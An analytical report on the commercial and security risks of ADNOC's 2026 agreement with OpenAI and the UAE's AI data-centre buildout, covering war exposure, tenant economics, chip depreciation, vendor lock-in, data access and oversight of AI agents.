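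The UAE needs working subsea cables to export AI services, and even undamaged data centres could lose their foreign customers if the cables failed. Cable cuts in the Red Sea slowed internet services in the UAE in September 2025, months before the war began. Repair ships have to stay in one place while they work, and few owners would send one into waters where Iran was attacking shipping. The UAE has some protection because many of its cables land at Fujairah, on the ocean side of the Strait of Hormuz.

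### Who travelled to ADIPEC

The war was already affecting the region's oil conferences before ADNOC signed with OpenAI. Saudi Arabia had postponed the WPC Energy Congress in Riyadh from April to October. When it opened, the chief executives of ExxonMobil, TotalEnergies, Shell, Chevron and BP were no longer on the programme, according to *Top oil executives dropped from event schedule after Riyadh attacks* (El Safty and Choukeir, 2026). The Saudi energy minister told attendees that "our gathering here does not mean the risk is gone", according to *Riyadh Attacks Disrupt Oil Majors' Summit Plans* (MarineLink, 2026).

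Later that month ExxonMobil and Chevron cancelled their executives' trips to ADIPEC over security concerns, but Sam Altman still attended. Traders were worried about new American attacks on Iran and Iranian retaliation. Trump had said he would not attack before the midterm elections on 3 November, the day after the signing, but then raised the possibility of another operation.

The travel decisions of Altman and the oil executives reveal little about how their companies judge the risks in the Gulf, because a trip is easy to make or cancel. ExxonMobil and Chevron changed their executives' travel plans but announced no withdrawal from the region. Altman had an agreement to sign and a customer to please, whereas an oil executive could miss the conference without losing a contract. His visit shows that OpenAI values Abu Dhabi's business, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would put its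 most important computing within range of Iranian missiles.

### Whether foreign companies will keep building

Winston Ma, the investor who warned that Gulf projects could end up without servers, expects the big Western cloud companies to become more cautious. He thinks they will probably rearrange their global networks of data centres to hedge against the war. He believes Gulf governments would still build, but that they also need clarity about American rules.

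Khazna said that demand had not slowed and that its customers had not lost confidence. Ma and Khazna could both be right, because a bank in Dubai still needs local computing during a war, while an American AI developer can build its next gigawatt of capacity in Texas. Many customers of Khazna's existing data centres need local computing, but the campus depends on developers that can build elsewhere.

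A managing director at FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data centre operators in the region, found a similar split among investors. The war had not deterred local investors, but foreign ones were more divided, with some moving ahead almost as quickly as before and others preferring to wait. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centres to buy now and sell later at a higher price. Its plan shows confidence in the region's future, although it also suggests that the group thinks the war has made data centres there cheap.

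Amazon's response looks more like the caution Ma predicted than a retreat. The company says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt for Abu Dhabi, Amazon's planned 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia would cost about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the $220 billion it has committed to capital spending in 2026. In the weeks before its September announcement about the lost data, Amazon unveiled a $6 billion data centre campus in Louisiana, its third in the state.

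A foreign company loses little by waiting, since it can build elsewhere in the meantime, but G42 would lose much more. Until a tenant signs, it would own either idle chips or the empty buildings that Ma described.

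## How commentators read the deal and the commercial risks they named

When Sam Altman signed with ADNOC on 2 November 2026, OpenAI was also trying to raise money in the Gulf. That day, Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) presented the agreements as deepening OpenAI's ties with the UAE during a large funding round, and as a boost to the country's AI plans, which the Iran war was putting under pressure. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, cited reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

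The timing does not prove that either side made one deal a condition of the other. ADNOC had chosen OpenAI's models for ENERGYai two years earlier, so it had its own reasons to sign. But a company that wants Gulf funds to join its next financing round has good reason to offer attractive terms to a Gulf state's oil company.

Stanciuc described the ADNOC agreement as part of OpenAI's effort to sell to large companies, which had already produced partnerships with several big consulting firms. The two readings are compatible, because OpenAI needs to show investors contracts with large companies.

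The warmest comment came from an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial published the day after the signing, argued that the city was showing how "advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another". The newspaper belongs to a company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who also chairs Mubadala, a party to one of the agreements OpenAI signed the day before. The government's permit project is a fair test of the editorial's argument because officials can trace each permit check to a rule. The argument fits ADNOC's system less well, since planning an oil field faster doesn't show that government is reliable.

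### Comment on Gulf AI policy in general

Many of the commercial warnings concern the Gulf's AI plans as a whole, not ADNOC. Al Eqtisadiah pointed out in September that the region's data centre projects depend on foreign partners such as OpenAI and risk higher costs. *海湾砸2500亿布局AI 后石油时代新增长引擎启动* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, summarises a research note that lists the risks as reliance on foreign chips and cloud services, a shortage of skilled people and pressure on water. The note still concludes that cheap energy, rich state funds and a good location give the region a clear advantage. The site does not name the note's publisher, so the figures are only a rough guide.

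According to those figures, the Gulf has a little over 1% of the world's data centre capacity but about 7% of the capacity under construction. The Gulf states produce about 2% of world economic output. Unless their own companies and governments use far more computing than others do, much of the new capacity will need customers from elsewhere.

### Too few customers

The BBC's report draws a comparison with Emirates, the Dubai airline that helped turn a small country into a global hub for air travel. Emirates fills its planes with people flying between other countries, so it doesn't depend on the UAE's population. Those passengers stop in Dubai to change planes, but data can travel from London to Mumbai without stopping on the way, so the UAE has to give customers another reason to use its data centres.

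For American developers, that reason could be the difficulty of building at home. AGSI reports that Silicon Valley companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, and that the UAE and Saudi Arabia hope to attract it. The companies may not end up signing leases there, though.

By a rough calculation, G42 would have to rent out about 68% of a one-gigawatt cluster to cover its costs before staff and insurance. Epoch AI estimates that such a cluster costs $37.9 billion. If G42 borrowed 70% of that at 6% interest, replaced the computer equipment after five years and paid four cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity, the cluster would cost about $8.2 billion a year. The 68% figure assumes that tenants would pay $12 million a megawatt each year, well below the $20 million that Together AI expects from its own customers in Saudi Arabia.

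ADNOC can fill only a small part of the cluster. AIQ's contract with ADNOC averages $113 million a year, and if ADNOC spent all of that on computing, it would rent about nine megawatts. Filling the cluster would take more than a hundred such customers.

Selling software abroad would not necessarily fill the campus either. AIQ wants to sell its oil and gas tools in the United States, according to Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026), but an oil company in Texas would probably run them on computers there. The sales would still count as AI exports and would show that AIQ can win customers who don't answer to Abu Dhabi's rulers.

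G42 can best protect itself by building in stages. A 100-megawatt building costs about $3.8 billion with its chips and other computer equipment. If that equipment makes up three-quarters of the total, the building alone costs about $950 million. If G42 waits for a signed lease before ordering the chips, an empty building will cost it much less.

### Reliance on OpenAI and a few other tenants

In May 2025 OpenAI was reportedly due to become one of the campus's main anchor tenants, according to Akin's *G42 and OpenAI to Help UAE Develop One of World’s Biggest Data* (2025). An anchor tenant rents a large part of a site early on. Its lease helps the owner borrow, because lenders can see who will pay the rent, but the lease's value depends on the tenant's finances.

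OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that this was roughly unchanged from two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

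At that rate, a $20 billion to $30 billion funding round would cover five and a half to eight months of losses. OpenAI had already raised $122 billion in 2026, and an adjusted operating loss is not the same as cash spent, so the company is not about to run out of money. But growth alone won't end the losses. If quarterly revenue tripled again while costs doubled, the quarterly loss would grow to about $11.8 billion.

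OpenAI could afford the first 200 megawatts of the campus, which at $12 million a megawatt would cost $2.4 billion a year, or about 5% of its annualised revenue. The full gigawatt would take 24%. OpenAI has also signed contracts for ten gigawatts in the United States, which at the same rate would cost $120 billion a year once fully running, more than twice its current revenue. Its revenue has to grow a great deal before it can pay for everything it has ordered, and the 800 megawatts still to come in Abu Dhabi would be among the easier parts to postpone.

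Other companies could take OpenAI's place. Microsoft is a much safer tenant, and Anthropic would need more computing power if it took customers from OpenAI. American export rules make a switch to Anthropic harder, because it is not on the list of companies that can use newly imported chips in the UAE without a licence. G42 could also ask OpenAI to pay part of its rent in advance or provide a guarantee from a stronger company.

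### Investor, landlord and customer of the same company

Mubadala has three connections to OpenAI. It helped found MGX, which owns OpenAI shares. It backed G42, which is building the campus for OpenAI and others. In November it also agreed to use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. The wider Abu Dhabi state has the same connections on a larger scale.

| Role | Who has it | What they hope to gain | What they could lose |
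|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | MGX | A higher share price | Some or all of the money invested |
| Landlord in Abu Dhabi | G42 and Khazna | Rent | Rent, and the value of unused chips |
| Landlord in America | MGX, through Vantage | Rent and resale profits | Part of its investment in the sites |
| Customer | ADNOC, Mubadala and the government | Cheaper or better work | The cost of moving to another supplier |

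In good years these roles support each other. MGX's investment helps OpenAI rent computing from G42, and ADNOC's payments add to OpenAI's revenue. Some of the money Abu Dhabi invests can therefore come back as rent. That makes the campus look busier than it would if all its rent came from OpenAI's sales to outside customers.

Buying software just to raise the value of MGX's stake in OpenAI would still make no sense for ADNOC. Suppose investors valued OpenAI at 15 times its yearly revenue and MGX owned 2% of it. A contract worth $100 million a year would add $1.5 billion to OpenAI's value and, on paper, $30 million to the value of MGX's stake. ADNOC would have spent more than three times that amount in the first year.

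The losses could happen at the same time. If OpenAI failed to raise the money it wanted, its share price would fall and it might cancel the next part of its lease. Investors would probably become more cautious about other AI developers too, which would make it harder for G42 to find a new tenant. OpenAI might also raise its prices or drop less profitable products, and ADNOC would then have to pay more or rebuild its agents.

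Suppose a fund has three investments of $1 billion, and each has a 10% chance of becoming worthless. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If all three depend on the same company, it could be as high as 10%. The expected loss is $300 million either way, but a complete loss is up to a hundred times more likely in the second case.

The same government also backs many of the investments. AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026) describes how the region's funds are playing a growing role in their home economies. A fund that invests mainly abroad can help the state when the home economy is weak, but one that owns local data centres may lose money just then, especially in a war.

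The UAE says it has put more than $147 billion into AI since 2024, according to The Jakarta Post's *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy* (2025). That total includes up to $58 billion for the data centre in France, so it counts pledges as well as money already spent. Much of it is unrelated to OpenAI, and MGX's large gain on Anthropic gives MGX some protection if OpenAI falls behind a rival. Owning shares in several AI developers would help much less if investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

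*Alterra's investments designed to hedge against AI bubble, says chief executive* (Cabral, 2026) appeared on the day ADNOC signed with OpenAI. In it, Majid Al Suwaidi, who heads Alterra, the UAE's $30 billion climate fund, says its investments are meant to hold up if AI companies turn out to be worth far less than investors have paid. Such a fund is useful protection, but less so if the power projects it finances depend on selling electricity to data centres. Oil is a better hedge in one respect, because most demand for it comes from transport and industry, which would keep buying if OpenAI failed.

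### Falling prices and ageing chips

New chips usually do more work per dollar and per watt, so the rent for old ones tends to fall. The table shows how falling rent could affect the one-gigawatt cluster over five years. The figures are based on all the capacity being rented, a starting rent of $12 million per megawatt and total costs of $40.9 billion over the period.

| Yearly fall in rent | Rent over five years (billion dollars) | Left after costs (billion dollars) |
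|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 19.1 |
| 10% | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 40.3 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 33.3 | −7.6 |

A five-year lease at a fixed price would move the risk of falling computing prices from G42 to the tenant. The tenant would want a discount in return, and would have a strong reason to renegotiate if market prices fell far enough. Lower prices would help the UAE as a buyer, because ADNOC and the government would pay less for the computing their AI agents use.

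Replacing the chips is a recurring expense that oil producers don't have on this scale. At Epoch AI's prices, the computer equipment for all five gigawatts would cost about $142 billion. Replacing it every five years would cost about $28 billion a year, or 23% of what the UAE earned from oil and gas exports in 2024. AI exports would have to cover that expense before they could replace any oil income.

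Chips still work after five years, and answering routine questions or summarising maintenance logs doesn't require the newest ones. If G42 could use its equipment for eight years instead of five, the yearly cost for each gigawatt would fall from $5.7 billion to $3.6 billion. Spare electricity and land would help Abu Dhabi do this, because it could build next door for new chips and keep the old ones running. The owner of a crowded site with no spare power has to remove old chips to make room.

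### Scarce specialists

A shortage of skilled people matters less for renting out chips than for making products with them. A large data centre needs thousands of workers during construction but only a few hundred to run it. For every big customer, Inception 42 needs rarer employees who understand both oil reservoirs and AI agents.

The UAE can hire abroad more easily than most countries. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and salaries are free of income tax. It also already has an AI university and G42's 23,000 employees. But foreign specialists can leave, and a war gives them a reason to. Training people locally takes longer. A child who began AI lessons at school in 2025 won't be an experienced engineer until the late 2030s.

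Basic training is much quicker but achieves less. ADNOC began introducing Microsoft's generative AI tools in November 2023, trained more than 40,000 employees and reported that more than 90% used them, according to The Media Line. The reported gain was more than 70,000 working hours a month. That equals the work of more than 400 people, but it is only about an hour and three-quarters per trained employee, or roughly 1% of a working month.

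ADNOC hopes for much more from agents, which could also relieve the shortage of specialists by doing some of their work. Experts would still need to check the agents' work, and a company that let agents do all its junior engineers' work might have no senior engineers twenty years later.

### Reliance on foreign models

OpenAI can change its prices or retire a model even if US export rules stay the same. The longer ADNOC uses Frontier, the harder it will be to leave, because its engineers will have written more instructions, tests and connections for OpenAI's models. To switch to a cheaper model, ADNOC would have to repeat much of that work and find out where the new model makes different mistakes.

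Inception 42 could make it easier for ADNOC to replace OpenAI. The company will connect OpenAI's models to ADNOC's data, according to its chief executive's interview with CNN Business Arabic, *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»* (2026). If its engineers build those connections to work with any model, ADNOC can switch to another provider's models without starting again. OpenAI also designed its Frontier platform to manage agents built with other companies' software. But if ADNOC keeps its agents' permissions and work histories on Frontier, it will still depend on OpenAI for the platform.

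ADNOC also has other suppliers, including Microsoft, although many of Microsoft's AI products have used OpenAI's models. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes powerful, cheap Chinese open models as a way for Gulf states to get AI without political conditions. These models would strengthen ADNOC's position in negotiations with OpenAI, even if ADNOC never used them. Switching to them would still carry political risk, because it could upset Washington and endanger G42's supply of chips.

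A European supplier is another option. Alterra is working with Domyn, an Italian AI company, on a system for analysing climate data. ADNOC might do best to run a small part of its work on a second supplier's system at all times, to test how well it could take over the rest.

### Who can see ADNOC's data

By buying access to a model, ADNOC is also opening some of its most valuable information to other companies. Inception 42's engineers will need to see at least some of the data to connect it, G42 will run the computers that process it, and OpenAI may need technical records to find out why an agent failed. Even the questions managers ask could reveal ADNOC's plans. If they kept asking about the value of one field, an outsider might guess that ADNOC was planning to sell a stake in it.

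ADNOC has shared data with a foreign supplier before. According to JPT, its ENERGYai system draws on 70 years of company data and runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI's standard business terms exclude customer data from training unless the customer agrees, and ADNOC is large enough to negotiate stricter terms. ADNOC's foreign partners will also want a say, because they own shares in many of its fields and usually have agreements that limit who can see the data.

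Keeping the computers in the UAE makes it harder for a foreign government to seize them, but it doesn't put the data beyond foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American courts can order a provider under their jurisdiction to hand over customer data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. That could apply to OpenAI if it kept copies of ADNOC's records. G42 has reportedly promised to become a US company to keep its access to chips. That would bring the company hosting ADNOC's systems more firmly under the same law, so the UAE might give up some control over its data to get the chips.

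Encryption reduces the problem if ADNOC holds the keys, since a provider without them can't hand over readable files. But a model has to work on readable data, at least inside the chip. Recent Nvidia chips can keep data encrypted everywhere else, which would limit what G42's staff could see.

It is harder to settle who owns what the suppliers learn. AIQ spent six years developing its tools at ADNOC and now offers them to other oil companies. ADNOC owns part of AIQ, so it shares in the profits. But ADNOC would get no share if OpenAI used what it learned in Abu Dhabi to build a better product for ExxonMobil, even if OpenAI never copied any of ADNOC's records.

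### Agents in an oil business

The concern about agents is partly practical. *ОАЭ наращивают мощности для суверенного ИИ, но упираются в управление агентами* (2026), from the Russian technology publisher Open Systems, discusses UAE companies in general and does not mention ADNOC. It warns that a successful trial doesn't guarantee a measurable benefit for the whole business. As agents make more decisions alone, companies also have to settle what each agent may access, how to check its actions and who is responsible for them. Softline, an IT supplier cited in the article, adds that a company must be able to reconstruct an agent's reasoning, because a mistake can directly cost money. Softline has a commercial interest in stressing the difficulty, but the advice is sound.

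By May 2026 ADNOC was introducing thousands of agent and robotic applications, according to The Circuit, so it would have a lot to check. If a thousand agents each made a hundred decisions a day and ADNOC sent 1% of those decisions to a person, there would be a thousand reviews a day. At ten minutes each, they would keep about 21 people busy full time. Reviewing 10% would take about 210 people, and many of them would have to be the engineers ADNOC is short of.

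Responsibility also depends on the contract. Software suppliers usually limit what they will pay for a failure, often to the fees from a recent period. If an agent's bad advice helped destroy a $1 billion gas plant, a $100 million limit would leave ADNOC with at least 90% of the loss. OpenAI, which already spends twice what it earns, would be reluctant to accept a much higher limit. ADNOC therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its agents away from pump and valve controls until they have a long record of good advice.
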